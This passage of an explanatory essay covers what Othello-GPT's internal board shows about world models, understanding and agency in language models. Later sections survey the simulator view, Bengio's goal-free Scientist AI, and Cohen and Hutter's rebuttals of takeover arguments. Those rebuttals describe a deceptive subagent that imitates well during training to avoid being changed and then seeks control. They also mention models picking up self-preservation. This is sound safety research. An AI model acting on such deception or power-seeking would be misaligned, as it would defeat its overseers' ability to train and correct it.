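Copying the Leela experiment directly would work poorly on the synthetic model. That model was trained on random games, so no probe could reliably predict which legal move a player will choose two turns later. Researchers could instead test whether the model represents the boards that would follow each possible next move.

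The championship model would be more suitable, because strong players' replies are partly predictable. A probe for the reply would need to outperform a probe given only the present board and the next move, since those might be enough to guess the reply. Researchers would then have to edit the model's representation of the reply without changing its representation of the present board, and check whether its prediction for the current move changed as expected.

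## How the result was used in debates over understanding and agency

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell calls the Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models. People cited them mainly in the debate over whether systems trained to predict text understand anything. A separate debate about whether such systems have goals started from other arguments. The Othello result is often consistent with those arguments, but it played no part in them.

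In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay arguing that language models like GPT-3 are not agents. Li and colleagues released their paper on 25 October, so janus could not have cited it. In January 2023, Li's essay in The Gradient and gjm's post *Large language models learn to represent the world* described the experiment for a wider audience. *Against LLM Reductionism*, published on LessWrong on 8 March, links to gjm's post. Later that month, Nanda reported that the network encodes the board linearly.

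### Evidence against the surface-statistics view

In an essay in The Gradient, Li argues against the surface-statistics view but concludes only that Othello-GPT has an internal board that people can interpret and control. Li declines to say whether the crow, which represents the model in the essay's thought experiment, understands what it hears or is in any sense intelligent. The crow may not know that winning makes a player happy, or that a player once made bad moves on purpose to cheer up a friend.

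The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that prediction can produce only a list of correlations. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The rules of Othello and the list of moves together fix the colour of every disc, so a network that picks up the rules can recover the whole board. Text doesn't fix the state of the world, because two people can write the same sentence about different situations and most facts are never written down. Li points out that the board is a *sufficient statistic* for the next move, meaning that it contains everything in the move list that helps to predict that move. For real language models, Li adds, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text.

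According to Mitchell, the original paper impressed Olah and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. In a later review of *Large language models learn to represent the world*, gjm says people constantly describe language models as pushing symbols around with no model of the world. gjm calls the paper good evidence that even quite small transformers can do more than that.

Nanda already believed that a next-token predictor can form a world model, and he thought the experiment had convincingly settled that question. But he thought researchers would have to study large language models to find out whether those models do form them.

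Nanda gives several reasons for caution about extending the result to language models. Othello has a single world model that is sufficient for predicting legal moves, and language has nothing comparable. Othello-GPT also probably has more parameters than it needs, while language models always have fewer than they could use. A world model takes up parameters and space in the residual stream, so Nanda expects a language model to develop one only when it improves predictions enough to justify using that capacity. Often a method that uses less capacity is available. When people were discussing whether Microsoft's Bing Chat could play legal chess, Nanda pointed out that it might not need a model of the board, because a language model can locate a piece by looking up that piece's most recent move.

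Even a language model with a world model might not always use it, because it would be one circuit among many. Nanda expects that people will easily find prompts that trigger a different circuit and produce an answer that contradicts the world model. A few absurd answers therefore don't show that a language model has no world model.

Nanda valued the result mainly as evidence about how networks store information. Nanda's working assumption was that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Li and colleagues' paper seemed to be a counterexample, because linear probes failed while edits made with nonlinear probes worked. If the network had used a nonlinear code, reverse-engineering networks would have looked much harder. Nanda regards the finding that the code is linear as moderate evidence that the assumption holds in general. Because researchers can read the board halfway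 through the computation, they can also study how the network builds the board separately from how it uses it.

Mitchell found the linear probes convincing, but the bag-of-heuristics study then raised doubts about what kind of model the network had. Mitchell's essay concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. This conclusion is consistent with the judgement that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it. Mitchell suspects that large language models also rely on heuristics, in far greater numbers, which would explain why they are much less brittle than older networks but still fail in sufficiently novel situations. Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of heuristics and abstract models too, so finding heuristics in a network doesn't by itself distinguish it from people.

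### Two philosophical readings

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss the Othello experiments in detail. They start from an account on which a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can misrepresent the thing.

Their example of information without representation is a pond. If you throw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a probe could recover information that a network doesn't represent. The edits to Othello-GPT show that the network uses the information. They also show that its internal board can be wrong, since after an edit the board doesn't match the moves the network received, and the network predicts moves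 that are legal on the wrong board.

Millière and Buckner still call the evidence for world models tentative and limit it to toy domains. Networks tend to learn shortcuts until these stop improving their predictions, and a model of the real world would presumably be far harder to learn than a model of a board. A language model would acquire one only if its training text contained enough information about the relevant parts of the world and the pressure to predict well were strong enough. Random Othello games easily meet both conditions. In 2024, Millière and Buckner saw limited evidence that most language models met them. They also noted the lack of intervention experiments on the most capable models, partly because companies keep those models' weights secret.

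A 2021 experiment by B. Z. Li, Nye and Andreas found something similar in a setting closer to ordinary language. They studied models trained on written instructions for moving coloured liquids between beakers. They took two texts, each of which emptied a different beaker, and combined parts of the models' activations for both. The mixture represented a situation in which both beakers were empty, and no real text corresponded to it. The models then generated instructions that fitted this situation more often than those generated from either text alone, though not always. The experiment used sentences instead of game moves, but the world they described was almost as small as Othello's.

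Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three levels. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, *state-of-the-world understanding*, it connects concepts into facts and may keep those facts up to date. At the highest, *principled understanding*, it grasps a rule that replaces a collection of separate facts. Their example of this is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock, by treating them as rotations. They place Othello-GPT at the second level because it updates its internal representation of the board during the game.

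Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection about climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but someone with the right knowledge could still find jet streams in its calculations. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams, so a decodable board may not show that Othello-GPT understands the board. They offer three replies:

- A linear probe can read the whole board, so the network has not buried it in a tangle that only a powerful decoder could sort out.
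- The directions for neighbouring squares tend to lie close together, so the code partly mirrors the layout of the board.
- Changing the encoded board changes the predicted moves.

The reply about layout is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some of the pattern may come from the probing method and that they did not test whether the network uses it. Linear readability isn't enough, since Brodjian and colleagues' edits failed on some boards that linear probes could read almost perfectly. The causal evidence is better, though a critic could answer that moving a simulated jet stream would also change the forecast. But the climate model has no separate variable for the jet stream that the rest of the program reads. Othello-GPT has something close to this for every square, so the linear and causal evidence together are more convincing than either alone.

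Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly, which biologists study in place of more complicated organisms. They warn against assuming that a model which can track an Othello board, a closed system with complete information, could also track the wider world. Their account of understanding also doesn't require goals, since a network could connect facts perfectly without preferring one outcome to another.

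### The simulator view

Before powerful language models existed, AI safety researchers expected three kinds of system: agents that would pursue a built-in goal, genies that would carry out orders, and oracles that would answer questions. *Simulators*, as Scott Alexander explains it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that GPT-3 was none of these. One user asked it a question and got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer. The model could have given the better answer the first time, but it was continuing a text, and nothing in the first prompt suggested that the answer should be clever.

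janus called such a model a *simulator*. The laws of physics determine how a situation develops without aiming at any outcome, and a language model similarly determines how a text develops. The text may contain characters with goals, which janus called *simulacra*, but the goals belong to the characters. We could say that the model has the goal of predicting text, but this is like saying that physics has the goal of making things obey physical law.

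Alexander adds that someone whose goal was to predict a manuscript's text accurately might call a librarian at Oxford and ask what it says. GPT didn't consider doing this, even if it could have explained how to make the call.

Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, state the view as two hypotheses. The *simulator hypothesis* is that a model optimized strongly enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text. The *prediction orthogonality hypothesis*, which comes from janus, is that such a model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, without its own objective favouring those goals. For example, when the model continues an adventure story, it adds enemies because stories usually have them. This improves the prediction even though it harms the hero.

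Neither Astral Codex Ten nor Bereska and Gavves cite Othello-GPT, but the result fits their view well. A network trained only on lists of moves learned to track the board, as we would expect under the simulator hypothesis. Its predictions also show no sign of a goal. If the network had the goal of making Black win, it would have to give extra probability to moves that help Black, but Chawla and colleagues' network matched the ideal probabilities almost exactly. This doesn't prove that the network has no goal, since a preference that appeared only in rare positions would hardly change the average.

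### Designing a predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to deliberately build systems that have knowledge without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues argue that a system can model agents, including deceptive ones, without being an agent itself. Their case doesn't depend on Othello-GPT, which is at most a small example of the separation between knowledge and goals that they want.

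Ordinary language models don't meet their standard, because developers train them to imitate or please people. A model that imitates people may pick up human tendencies such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people write what they do.

Bengio and colleagues propose two safeguards because the system might otherwise develop goals. They would keep the training objective independent of anything the system does in the real world, so that training never rewards it for influencing events. They would also have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This might help with an election forecast, for example. Publishing a forecast can change how people vote, so several different forecasts might each come true if published, and a system with a preference could choose among them. If it has to predict the result in a world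 where its forecast has no influence, only one answer is correct.

The system could then act as a guardrail for other AIs. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This is not a strong argument on its own, because networks that play good chess are also a tiny share of all possible networks, and training finds them because it rewards good chess. The argument also needs the claim that having its own goals wouldn't help a predictor predict. Bengio and 15 co-authors make a claim of this type in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*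 (2026), where they say that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

### A world model as part of an agent

Someone can accept all this and still think that world models bring us closer to building agents. A planner has to predict what its actions would lead to, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. If a network already has such a model, the rest of a planner may be easy to add. Even Othello-GPT could become part of a planner with only a short program around it.

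Millière and Buckner cite the Othello experiments as evidence about representation and discuss agents separately. They report that many theorists regard a language model as one component of an agent, alongside components such as memory, planning and action. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model estimates how relevant each of the robot's skills is to an instruction, and another component estimates how likely the skill is to succeed at that moment. The system multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product. For example, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for relevance but only 0.1 for success because the sponge is out of reach, while "go to the sink" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink. The system as a whole pursues the goal, and the language model only estimates relevance.

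Millière and Buckner point out that the goals of language agents ultimately come from a prompt that a person wrote, so these systems lack full autonomy. That limit matters more for whether they are agents in a demanding philosophical sense than for what they can do.

Bengio agrees with this part of the argument. The guarantees in the 2026 paper concern agency that arises within the predictor, and do not prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agentic system. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio even proposes building an agent on top of a predictor that has not been trained with reinforcement learning. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics doubt whether the approach would be technically solid in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced AI is improving so quickly and is so expensive to match. Bengio and people who expect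 agents to emerge still disagree about what can form inside a predictor before anyone builds anything around it.

One reason to expect agents to form in language models is that the models learn mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose. Bereska and Gavves suggest that a model may have to simulate the thinking behind a conversation to predict it accurately. If a character is working out how to escape from a locked room, predicting the next paragraph well may require working that out too. In the rhyme experiments, a small example of this, Claude 3.5 Haiku often represented a rhyming word before it wrote the words leading up to it. A good enough simulation of planning produces real plans. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a user who asks a model for the best way to obtain paperclips. A model that took "best" literally would have to simulate something extremely good at obtaining paperclips,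 and a careless user might run whatever code it recommended.

Random Othello games can't test this argument, because nobody in them was trying to achieve anything. The experiments also used probes trained to find discs, which won't find a goal. These limits are a good reason not to cite Othello-GPT as proof that predictors lack goals, but they aren't evidence that predictors have goals. The synthetic model's training objective is a separate reason to expect that it has none.

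Branwen and Turner brought Othello-GPT into a discussion of agents. They debated whether a system trained to win would keep an accurate world model, which is the reverse of asking whether a system with a world model will become an agent.

### Could an agent form inside an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine and reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how some part of the system could take over its behaviour. Their reasoning applies to any predictor that contains a world model, though it doesn't depend on Othello-GPT.

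One of the six arguments, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that very good prediction may require choices about what to think about, and that those choices need a goal, which is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that makes these choices would try to gain control. Cohen and Hutter call this part the *subagent*. They accept for the sake of argument that it might exist, but deny that it would think of the outside world as something it can affect.

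They compare two models the subagent could use to choose its actions. In the simpler one, an action affects only the rest of the current computation. In the more complex one, it also affects the world outside the computer. Both fit the subagent's past experience equally well, because none of its actions has ever had a visible effect outside before the computation finished. The subagent has no reason to prefer the more complex model, so it would never consider taking over the world to improve a prediction.

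A system able to imitate people may already know about computers and their effects on the world, and Cohen and Hutter agree that the subagent may have a detailed model of Earth. But to choose between actions, it has to know what would follow from each of them, including those it never takes. A model of Earth as it is doesn't contain this information. The subagent would have to add a link from its possible actions to events on Earth, and a model with this link is more complex than one without it. Othello-GPT's record of the board differs from a forward model in a similar way.

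Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that a system which can simulate human planning must have the ability to plan somewhere inside it, and that this ability would discover the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning procedure takes a goal, a set of actions and an account of what the actions do, and outputs a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes, the plan might be to type a series of emails and payments. This would produce computers only if something sent the emails and made the payments, whereas an imitator would use the plan only to predict what a person would do.

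Suppose the championship model contained a small search for winning moves, although nobody has shown that it does. The search would look for Black's best move on one turn and White's best reply on the next. The network would use the result to predict the player's move, and could give it less weight if the player seemed weak, as Karvonen's chess networks appear to do. The network would then contain a real search, but as a whole it would not be trying to make either player win.

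Another of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, concerns deception. A subagent might imitate people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter point out that another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job would be to approve that part's answer, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler or gradually remove it. The subagent couldn't prevent this, because choosing whether to approve gives it almost no control over how training changes a large number of weights. They concede that the argument is not conclusive.

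The claim that a subagent never sees its actions affect the world is reasonable for a network that learns from a fixed collection of human text. It is much less reasonable for a network that runs programs during training, receives the results and is rewarded for success, because a model of how its outputs change the world would help it earn the reward. Cohen and Hutter apply their conclusion only to imitators, and they think some other kinds of AI are dangerous.

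### What does the goal-directed work

Leading language models are no longer pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all of them as reinforcement learning agents that training holds close to a purely predictive base model. In its standard form, this training maximizes

E[*r*] − *β D*(*π*‖*π*₀)

Here *r* is the reward, *π* gives the trained model's probabilities for each action and *π*₀ gives the base model's. *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalizes departures from the base model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales them to add up to 1.

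The earlier 4 by 4 Othello position shows how this changes a predictor. White can play B1, which loses against the best reply, or D4, which wins. A base model trained on random games gives each move a probability of 0.5. If the reward is 1 for the winning move and 0 for the losing one, the probability of D4 rises to about 0.73 with *β* = 1 and about 0.99 with *β* = 0.2. The board hasn't changed, but the model now gives D4 a higher probability because it leads to a win. The formula doesn't determine whether the model would find that move by looking ahead or by following a simpler rule.

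As of late 2026, language models work as agents on long tasks, and the same uncertainty applies to them. A model with web access can now look up a manuscript instead of guessing what it says. Astral Codex Ten predicted that GPT would not do this, however good it became at prediction. That claim was about models trained only to predict, so it may still be true of base models. The dispute is now about what inside these agents produces their goal-directed behavior.

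After the release of ChatGPT, Alexander extended the simulator view by arguing that rewarding a model for helpful answers makes it simulate a single character, a helpful assistant, rather than turning it into an agent. The goals would then belong to the character, which could still be dangerous if its goals were wrong. Much of the planning may instead happen outside the network, in the surrounding program and in written plans that the model reads back, as in the language agents that Millière and Buckner describe. Reinforcement learning may also have trained the model to form plans in its activations, as it did with the Sokoban network.

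More than one of these answers could be true of the same system, but researchers can test them separately. If the written plan directs the agent, rewriting the plan should change what the agent does. If a character directs it, replacing the character should change the agent's goals but not its knowledge. If the agent keeps pursuing the same goal after both changes, researchers would have to look for that goal in its activations.
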